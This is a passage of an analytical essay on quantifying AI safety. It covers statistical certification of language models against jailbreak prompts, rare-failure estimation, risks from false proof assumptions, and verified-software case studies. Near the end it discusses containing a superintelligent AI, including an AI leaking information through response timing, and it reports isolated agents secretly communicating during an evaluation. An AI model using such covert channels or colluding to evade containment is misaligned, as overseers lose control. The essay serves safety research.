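|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.045 | 0.15 |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.14 | 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.35 | 0.22 |

The perfect record in Atlanta doesn't show that the cars are safer than human drivers there, because average human drivers would have about a 15% chance of covering the same distance without such a crash.

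Dividing the miles by software version causes the same difficulty. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so the cars on the road today may differ from those that drove many of the recorded miles. A new version would need about 14 million miles without a serious injury to show that it beats the human rate. Waymo combines all its versions because smaller samples have less statistical power. Combining them is reasonable for measuring the service's overall effect, but it doesn't establish that the latest update is safe. Waymo uses a separate process to decide whether to release a new version, and uses the mileage data as a check afterwards.

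The comparison also covers only surface streets in cities with little snow, so it provides almost no information about the freeway construction zones that led to California's ban. Even on surface streets, an average can hide large differences. The cars had 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections than human drivers, but only 48% fewer rear-end crashes.

Testing cannot yet establish much stricter limits. If the cars average 20 miles per hour, they would have to drive 60 billion miles without a catastrophe to establish a limit of one in a billion hours. That is about 220 times as far as they have driven.

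### Certifying language models by sampling

Testing a language model costs much less than testing a car. To certify a model statistically, researchers first define a distribution of prompts, for example by writing a program that combines a harmful request with a randomly chosen jailbreak. They draw prompts from it, judge whether each response is safe and calculate a confidence interval for the probability of a safe response. If 1,000 responses in a row are safe, they can claim with 95% confidence that at least 99.7% of responses to such prompts are safe. To claim with the same confidence that at most one response in 10,000 is unsafe, they need about 30,000 safe responses in a row.

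The *Lumos* certificates are of this kind, and their average lower bound of 52% is far below any plausible safety threshold. The interval for the three worst prompts runs from zero to 21%. A sample of only 16 responses, none of them safe, would give an interval that wide at 95% confidence.

A certificate of this sort doesn't cover prompts from outside the distribution, or the same prompts in different proportions. It also doesn't cover an updated model or, if the researchers sampled single prompts, a long conversation. Attackers can choose their prompts and try again. If one in 10,000 prompts from the distribution produces a harmful response, someone who draws a million of them should expect about 100 harmful responses.

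The test result also depends on how the responses are judged. If a program decides which responses are safe and overlooks a tenth of the harmful ones, the true rate of harmful responses is higher than the measured rate. The result also bounds only how often the model writes harmful responses, not the harm that readers might do with what it writes.

### Searching for rare failures

Testers can use their trials more efficiently through importance sampling, which means concentrating on dangerous situations and then correcting for how rare they are. Suppose a grid controller fails only in severe storms, which occur on one day in 10,000, and it fails in 1% of them. Its failure rate is one in a million per day, so testers who simulate randomly chosen days will probably need about a million to see one failure. If they simulate 10,000 storm days instead, they should see about 100 failures. They can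 then divide the observed rate of 1% by 10,000 to get the failure rate per day.

In general, let p(x) be the probability of situation x in deployment and q(x) its probability in the tests. The estimated risk is the average over all tests of:

fail(x) × p(x)/q(x)

Here, fail(x) is 1 if the system fails and 0 if it doesn't. The ratio p(x)/q(x) reduces the weight of situations that the testers chose too often.

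This requires accurate values of p(x). If storms actually occur on one day in 1,000, the estimate above is ten times too low. The tests also have to cover the conditions in which failures occur. If the controller has a bug that shows up on one calm day in a million, tests of storms will never find it. The testers could add ordinary days to look for unsuspected bugs, but a limit on how often those bugs alone cause failures would again follow the rule of three.

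The search is especially hard for language models because there are so many possible prompts. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that importance sampling over prompts often finds no prompt that triggers the rarest outputs. The method then estimates their probability as zero, which is misleading in a safety test because it suggests that these outputs can't occur.

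Another method divides a rare event into less rare stages. Suppose a power line usually runs at 50°C and fails at 90°C. Testers could estimate the chance that it reaches 60°C, then the chance that it goes on from there to 70°C, and so on. If each of the four chances is one in 100, the risk of failure is their product, or one in 100 million. With 10,000 runs per stage, about 100 runs at each stage would reach the next temperature, so testers could estimate this risk with only 40,000 runs. But the method needs some measurement that gives warning of the failure, so it won't help with a backdoor that gives none.

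Developers can also test a system on dangerous situations from past accidents. Waymo simulated fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, with its own software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. This is good evidence about situations where people make fatal mistakes, but it doesn't test for mistakes that people rarely make, such as driving between the cones of a closed freeway lane.

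### Estimating risk from a model's structure

A more ambitious approach is to use a model's internal structure to calculate how often it fails, without waiting for a failure. As a simple example, suppose one unit in a network receives a signal that follows a bell curve, and the unit triggers a harmful output when the signal is more than six standard deviations above average. The formula for the bell curve puts the probability of a harmful output at about one in a billion. We would need about three billion trials to establish a limit that low by sampling.

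*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compared methods of this sort with importance sampling. The structural methods fitted a simple distribution to numbers inside the model and extrapolated to values too rare to appear in a sample. Each method was scored on its errors across eight kinds of input, with lower scores being better. On two small models, the best structural method averaged 3.8 and 4.9, and one importance-sampling method did better, averaging 2.2 and 3.2. Giving the same estimate every time scored 6.5 and 6.9. According to *Low probability estimation*, a later talk by Hilton, methods that use the model's internals still did better than ordinary sampling.

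Extrapolation of this kind works only if the fitted distribution has the right shape at its extremes. The 2026 paper on rare events reports that the numbers inside language models often include large outliers, and that the resulting errors mostly make rare outputs look more common than they are. Overestimating their frequency is safer than underestimating it, but it can lead developers to reject a safe model.

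Hilton's colleagues at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, then turned to simpler networks. *Competing with sampling* described ARC's new goal for 2025 as doing better than random sampling at understanding what networks produce. It proposed the matching sampling principle, a conjecture that some mechanistic method can always do at least as well as sampling, on average over random networks of a given type. Mechanistic methods never assume that unexamined behaviour resembles examined behaviour.

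*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* illustrates the difference by estimating what share of the whole numbers up to about a billion have an even number of prime factors. Suppose we check 1,000 of them at random and find that 520 do. Sampling gives an estimate of 52%. A mechanistic method might start by presuming that each number has a 50% chance, and that checking one reveals nothing about the others. The 20 cases above the expected 500 then raise the estimate only from 50% to 50.000002%. This is much closer to the truth, but only because the presumption is a good one.

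For neural networks, ARC starts with the distribution of the inputs and works through the layers in order, using summary numbers for each layer's outputs, such as the average and the spread, to calculate the same numbers for the next layer. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026) showed, in theory and in experiments, that this takes substantially less computation than sampling to produce an equally accurate estimate for wide multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), a basic type of network, with random weights. ARC has also developed methods for several related problems and launched a public contest to improve on its algorithms.

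ARC eventually wants to estimate how often an advanced model would cause a catastrophe, and train the model until the estimate is acceptably low. Several steps are missing. The estimates are accurate on average over random networks, but training makes a network far from random. ARC hopes to watch training, record each new piece of structure as it appears and pass it to the estimator. Watching training may be essential, because most cryptographers believe a program can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can learn more from its code than from its inputs and outputs.

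Developers would also need a mathematical definition of a catastrophe and a description of the inputs the model will receive. ARC is willing to learn about the inputs from samples because the world, unlike a model, has not been through training that might make it fool the developers.

Even a very accurate estimate would not meet ARIA's standard unless it came with a proof that the true risk is no higher. ARC's methods rely on presumptions of independence that may be false for a particular network. ARC's researcher expects that whenever one is false, someone could find a structural reason and correct the estimate. But he writes that ARC doesn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to do this, and that it would be "a huge red flag" if that continued.

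## The chance that the proof's assumptions are false

A proved bound holds only if the proof's assumptions are true. Let A mean that all of them are true, and let F mean that something unsafe happens. Then:

P(F) = P(F and A) + P(F and not A)

The proof limits P(F and A) to ε, and P(F and not A) can't exceed P(not A). This gives a limit on the real risk:

P(F) ≤ ε + P(not A)

Suppose developers have proved that the risk is at most one in a billion, but there is a 1% chance that at least one of the proof's assumptions is false. The inequality then shows only that the real risk is at most about 1%. A proof a thousand times stricter would lower that limit by less than one in a billion.

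The inequality treats every false assumption as if it led to failure, which is too pessimistic. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, a paper about estimates for very rare catastrophes, start from an exact version:

P(F) = P(F given A) × P(A) + P(F given not A) × P(not A)

In their example, a report gives the probability of a catastrophe as one in a billion. They suppose that the report's argument has a one-in-1,000 chance of being flawed, and that if it is flawed, the catastrophe has a one-in-1,000 chance of happening. The total probability of the catastrophe is then just over one in a million, which is about a thousand times the report's figure and about a thousandth of the chance that the argument is flawed.

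Here are some other combinations:

| Proved bound | Chance of a false assumption | Chance of failure if one is false | Total risk, at most about |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 100% | 1 in 100 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 1% | 1% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 1% | 1 in 5,000 |

If both chances are 1%, tightening the proof from one in 10,000 to one in a billion only halves the total risk.

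If an assumption is false, the chance of failure depends on which assumption it is. A wrong figure for how quickly repair crews arrive in July may make no difference. But the machine with a proved 0.23% risk of overheating is certain to overheat eventually if q is 0.5. Failure is also much more likely if training has favoured a controller that exploits the world model's mistakes. Developers who use a low figure for this chance therefore need to justify it.

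The verifier can't supply either number. A proof can allow for doubt about one of its parts, for example by replacing a failure rate with a range. But as Ord and colleagues point out, no argument can fully allow for the possibility that it is flawed. That would take a further argument, which could also be flawed.

### How often careful arguments are wrong

To estimate the chance of a flaw, Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. For a power grid, the theory would be the laws of electricity, the model would describe this particular grid, and the calculations would derive the risk from the model. If calculation mistakes are independent of the rest, the chance that the whole argument is sound is:

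P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct)

Calculation mistakes are common even when people have strong reasons to avoid them. About 1–2% of the drug doses that hospital staff give are wrong. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, about 11% of statistical results contained errors, mostly from rounding and copying. A proof checker removes nearly all such mistakes, which is a large gain for a long argument.

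A proof checker doesn't detect errors in the model that a proof assumes. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the designers predicted an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15. Fallout reached parts of the Marshall Islands and killed a Japanese fisherman. The designers understood the underlying physics, but their model left out the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. A proof checker would have accepted a correct calculation from that model.

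The safety case for the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York, had a subtler flaw. Physicists had put the risk that the collider would create a planet-destroying form of matter at less than two in a billion per year. After it had run for five years, Tegmark and Bostrom noticed that the argument relied on the Earth's survival as evidence of safety, which is weaker evidence than it looks because nobody would be alive to observe the alternative. Their corrected limit was even lower, at one in a trillion per year, so the original conclusion seems to have been right despite the flaw. But the original argument took about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3%, which is 1.5 million times the physicists' limit.

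Extremely small probability estimates deserve suspicion because the chance that such an estimate is mistaken is far greater than the probability it gives. For example, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ that the Large Hadron Collider would cause a black-hole disaster.

If an argument puts a risk at one in a billion, the estimate has almost no room to fall, so nearly any alternative to the argument raises the total. For moderate risks, doubt about the argument could often just as well mean that the risk is lower than estimated. Another objection is that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can prove that dropping a pencil won't end the world. Ord and colleagues reply that not dropping the pencil seems just as likely to end it, so the two possibilities cancel out.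 They don't cancel out for a system that could cause a disaster in ways people can already describe.

### Where a false assumption can enter

A safety argument for a grid controller could go wrong in at least six places:

| Part of the argument | Example of a false assumption |
|---|---|
| World model | Ice never forms on the lines |
| Specification | Any outage under ten minutes is acceptable, however often it happens |
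| Context set | The grid never leaves the conditions that the set describes |
| Proof checker | The checker never accepts an invalid proof |
| Hardware | The computer's memory never corrupts an order |
| Match with the deployed system | The installed program is the one in the proof |

Each of these contains many smaller assumptions, and their risks add up. If a proof relies on 1,000 assumptions and each has a one-in-10,000 chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. For the sum of the risks to stay below one in 10,000, each assumption's chance of being false would have to be about one in ten million.

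A good track record can't easily justify extremely high confidence in a proof's assumptions. By the rule of three, it would take about 30,000 comparable projects without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that a method of writing assumptions goes wrong in fewer than one project in 10,000. No field has that many machine-checked proofs about physical systems. The closest evidence comes from verified software, but those proofs cover only what programs do, not what happens afterwards.

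### What happened to verified software

The most encouraging results come from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme at DARPA, the US defence research agency. *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017) describes how researchers used formal methods to protect vehicles from hackers. A "red team" of professional hackers first spent six weeks attacking the original vehicles and found serious weaknesses in all of them. The team could take over a small quadcopter in flight and crash its operator's computer.

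The researchers then rebuilt the quadcopter's software and proved, among other things, that it would ignore any message without valid credentials. The red team had the source code, the design documents and another six weeks, but couldn't break in. In the next phase, the researchers added an unverified camera program and gave the red team full control of the part of the computer that ran it. A verified program called seL4 separated that part from the flight controls. The red team destroyed the camera program while the quadcopter was flying, but couldn't affect the flight controls or get into anything else.

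This is impressive evidence that a proof can withstand capable opponents. However, the test included a finite number of attacks, and the account comes partly from people at the agency that ran the programme. The researchers also assumed that the hardware was correct and that attackers had no physical access to the vehicle. They proved that the quadcopter would act on valid messages that reached it, but an attacker with a radio jammer could stop messages from arriving.

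Assumptions of this sort failed in CompCert, a verified compiler (a program that translates code into instructions for a processor). Researchers tested compilers on randomly generated programs and found 325 bugs. Those in CompCert were all in an unverified part or in its description of the hardware. The researchers found none in its verified middle part after about six years of processor time, though they found some in the middle part of every other compiler they tested.

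For *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (2017), Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues searched three verified systems for bugs. Each system keeps copies of data on several servers and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. In more than eight months, the researchers found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols. Users and developers of four unverified systems had reported 12 protocol bugs in one year.

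The 16 bugs were all at the edges of the proofs:

- Eleven were in the code that connected the verified part to the network and the operating system. One proof assumed a reliable network, for example, but the servers sent data by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. A single lost message could prevent users from ever seeing an update.
- Two were in specifications. One specification didn't require a server to carry out each request only once. When Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines of code to disable the protection against duplicates, the program still passed verification. The developers replied that they had never meant to specify that property.
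- Three were in the verification tools. In one system, if the program that searched for proofs crashed, the tool reported that everything had passed, even a program that asserted something false. The developers had also shipped the wrong libraries, which made that program crash.

All three systems therefore relied on at least one false assumption. They were research prototypes, and three is a small sample, but the result makes a 1% chance of a false assumption look optimistic for a new and much larger proof. The study also supports the point that a false assumption needn't cause a failure. The 11 bugs in the connecting code could make servers crash, hang or misbehave. The five in the specifications and tools caused no wrong behaviour in the existing servers, though they could have let a faulty future version pass verification. The study probably missed some false assumptions, since Fonseca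 and colleagues didn't look for bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the core of the verifier.

Testing helped most with the parts that the proofs didn't cover. Fonseca and colleagues built tests for the connecting code, specifications and tools, and these tests detected 13 of the 16 bugs. One test deliberately breaks a program and checks whether verification fails, much like checking whether a bad controller can be "proved" safe.

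### The critique and the reply

Andrew Dickson thinks such gaps will prevent guaranteed safe AI from achieving its larger goals. In his forum post *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), he argued that formal verification won't provide strong guarantees against the major AI threats in the near term. Ammann replied to the post, and to a talk by Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025).

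Dickson mainly argues that proofs apply to symbols and not to the world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars, but their guarantee covered bugs in the program, not the landing. About half of all Mars missions have failed. According to one analysis, software accounts for about 20% of the risk, so perfect software would still leave about 80% of it.

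Ammann accepts that no model copies the world perfectly, but answers that a model can be accurate without being exact. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 45.

This is a good answer, because more cautious assumptions can greatly reduce the total risk. Suppose developers assume that demand for electricity never exceeds 900 megawatts. There is a 1% chance that this is false, but it lets them prove a risk of one in a million. If they allow for 1,000 megawatts instead, the chance of a false assumption might fall to one in 10,000, while the best risk they can prove rises to one in 20,000. The proved bound is 50 times weaker, but the limit on the real risk falls from about 1% to 0.015%. However, a more cautious model helps only with the quantities whose ranges it widens, so allowing for higher demand doesn't account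 for ice that the modellers forgot.

Dickson also argued that a useful proof would need impossibly detailed data about the starting state of the world. He mentioned that mapping one-millionth of a human brain had produced 1.4 petabytes. Ammann's position is stronger here. An exact prediction would need exact starting data, but a bound can cover a whole set of starting states, as ARIA's formula does.

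They disagree more sharply about biology. Dickson wrote that researchers would have to simulate a body of 36 trillion cells over a period of years to predict whether a new virus would harm people. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Hatfield-Dodds said in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that such proposals would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology".

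Ammann proposed a narrower check of whether any of the virus's proteins could help it enter a human cell. This would require a model of only a tiny patch of the cell's surface, but it would also reject some useful gene therapies. In a comment on the reply, Steve Omohundro, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, suggested that machines for making DNA could accept only sequences that a biosafety board had approved. Both ideas make the proof much easier by assuming part of the biology, so the proof's conclusion still depends on whether a virus that passes Ammann's check is in fact harmless, or whether everything on the board's list is safe.

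Dickson took proponents to mean that a guarantee requires a failure rate of zero. Ammann called this a false choice between certainty and rough estimates, since a proof can also establish that a probability is at most 1%. That correction is fair for the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. But Dickson also criticized *Provably Safe Systems*, by Max Tegmark and Omohundro, which makes stronger claims, and one reader complained that he had treated the two proposals as essentially the same.

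Dickson expected guarantees to cover only short periods. Ammann replied that these could still be useful if the system has to pass verification again before it continues, and shuts down or hands over to a backup if it doesn't pass. This works for a controller whose mistakes show up quickly, but not for one that keeps the power on by postponing maintenance, because the resulting failures may come after the guarantee ends.

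They also disagreed about how much AI would help. Dickson thought it would help people find proofs, but wouldn't transform modelling and specification until it was superintelligent, which would be too late. Ammann expected AI assistants to suggest parts of models and find surprising consequences, while people audited the results. AI systems have since become extremely good at proofs, as both expected, but that does little to settle their disagreement about modelling.

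Dickson's last argument is that someone who receives a machine with a proof can't easily tell whether its circuits match the ones in the proof, or whether it contains a back door or a manufacturing defect. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet can't inspect the machine at all. Dickson concluded that guarantees would require intensive and continuous physical inspections. Ammann suggested using cryptography to tie a certificate to a particular system, along with tamper-resistant hardware. These could reveal that someone had replaced the program, but not that a transistor had worn out, so some inspection would still be necessary.

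Ammann concedes much of what Dickson says about scope, describing guaranteed safe AI as a poor fit for chatbots and for problems that depend on what particular individuals do, but a better fit for power grids, supply chains and other systems that scientists understand well. One commenter, who had attended the workshop where researchers drafted the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, was frustrated that proponents talk about closed and well-understood domains when discussing feasibility, but about the need for guarantees on advanced AI in general when discussing importance. The complaint seems justified, because a verified power grid would usefully limit the harm that a hostile AI could do but wouldn't show that any advanced AI is safe.

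### Whether stating the assumptions helps

Ammann's most general defence is that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that guaranteed safe AI at least makes them explicit. This is a good reply to someone who prefers testing, because a developer who has run 30,000 trials without a failure still has to assume that deployment will resemble the trials. If there is a 1% chance that it won't, then by the same inequality the developer can't show that the risk of an unacceptable outcome is below about 1%.

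But the defence doesn't solve the numerical problem, because writing down "ice never forms on the lines" doesn't make ice any less likely. If the chance of a false assumption is 1% before the developers publish their list, it is still 1% afterwards. Even with a proved bound of one in a billion, they can then only claim that the chance of an unacceptable outcome is at most about 1%.

Auditors can use the list to look for mistakes, testers can attack the weakest assumptions, and monitors can check some of them while the system runs. Suppose a proof has 100 assumptions, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of being false. If a monitor and a backup can reliably deal with 90 of them, the chance that a false assumption goes unhandled falls from about 1% to about 0.1%. When a guarantee depends on assumptions, monitoring is one of the few ways to reduce the largest part of the risk. The same commenter's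 claim that monitoring would be "entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee" would be true only of an unconditional guarantee.

Ord and colleagues recommend a second argument that doesn't depend on the first. The safety report for the Large Hadron Collider gave three. The first was that any black holes would quickly decay. If they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have created similar ones without destroying the Earth. If that was wrong too, any black hole able to consume the Earth quickly would also have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

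A grid operator could similarly combine a proof about the controller with separate devices that limit how much load it can move at once. If each argument has an independent 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. But if both rely on an assumption that has a 0.5% chance of being false, the chance that both are flawed is at least 0.5%, and adding more arguments that rely on the same assumption can't reduce it below that.

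Even if such arguments were completely independent, it would take five of them to bring the doubt below one in a billion, and nobody could show that five arguments about the same grid are independent. Developers therefore gain little by making ε much smaller than their doubt about the assumptions. They would usually do better to work on a wider model, better monitoring or a different kind of safeguard, and to report their doubt alongside the proved bound.

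### Dalrymple's change of view

Dalrymple has since left his post at ARIA and changed his strategy, mainly because of an assumption that no proof about a single system would contain. In *Alignment with Awakening*, a 2026 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he explained that his work from 2022 to 2025 assumed that researchers would develop a safe method for using AI, and that international coordination would then ensure that everyone with enough computing power to be dangerous used that method or an equivalent.

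Dalrymple no longer considers this politically feasible. One reason was a Reuters report in late 2025 about a large Chinese effort to end the country's dependence on ASML, the Dutch company whose machines make the most advanced chips. Whether or not the effort succeeds, he thinks China's leaders have enough reason to believe it will that they won't agree to a general slowdown. He also thinks companies and governments don't see the risk as high enough to justify one.

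Time was another reason. In 2022, he expected the research to take five to ten years, but he now thinks it would have to be ready already to prevent the deployment of dangerous superintelligent systems. He has also become more hopeful about AI systems. He believes many will have good values, partly because he found some models from 2025 onwards wiser than their predecessors. He admits his own impressions influenced him more than the published evidence.

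Dalrymple is still confident in verification as a technical method, and he thinks developers could make safety cases for narrow applications if people can reliably audit the definition of a hazard. In his scheme, a superintelligent AI would work inside a secure container and solve problems that have exactly one correct answer. The developers might need about 50 tie-breaking rules to make the answer unique, such as requiring the smoothest possible design for a mask. The AI could then only give the answer or refuse, so it couldn't hide a message in its choice of design. Dalrymple estimates that such tasks generate 5–12% of GDP. This scheme also depends on assumptions. A commenter on Ammann's reply noted that an AI could still send information through the time it takes to answer.

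Dalrymple said explicitly that the proofs would show a disaster is unlikely only "if science is true". He thinks this condition is reasonable for infrastructure, because physicists have tested their theories at scales far beyond anything that affects a power grid. This is a strong argument that the theory is right, in Ord and colleagues' sense of "theory", but a weaker one that the models are. Castle Bravo's designers had adequate physics but still left out something that mattered. Dalrymple answers that thousands of scientists could audit the models with help from AI. That should lower the chance of an omission, though nobody yet knows by how much.

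He now sees the tools that ARIA is funding mainly as a way for well-intentioned AI systems to prove things to each other, so that they could form a coalition against hostile ones. In the interview, he imagined 20 AI systems working together, each with a one-in-1,000 chance of turning against its task on a given day, and said that a majority would never do so.

If the systems are independent, the chance that at least 11 of them turn on the same day is about 2 × 10⁻²⁸. A shared flaw or secret coordination is far more likely. Greenblatt (2026) reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated AI agents communicated with each other during an evaluation in July 2026. Dalrymple recommends using systems with different instructions and, ideally, different weights. This should make them less likely to fail together, although even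 different models can share blind spots.
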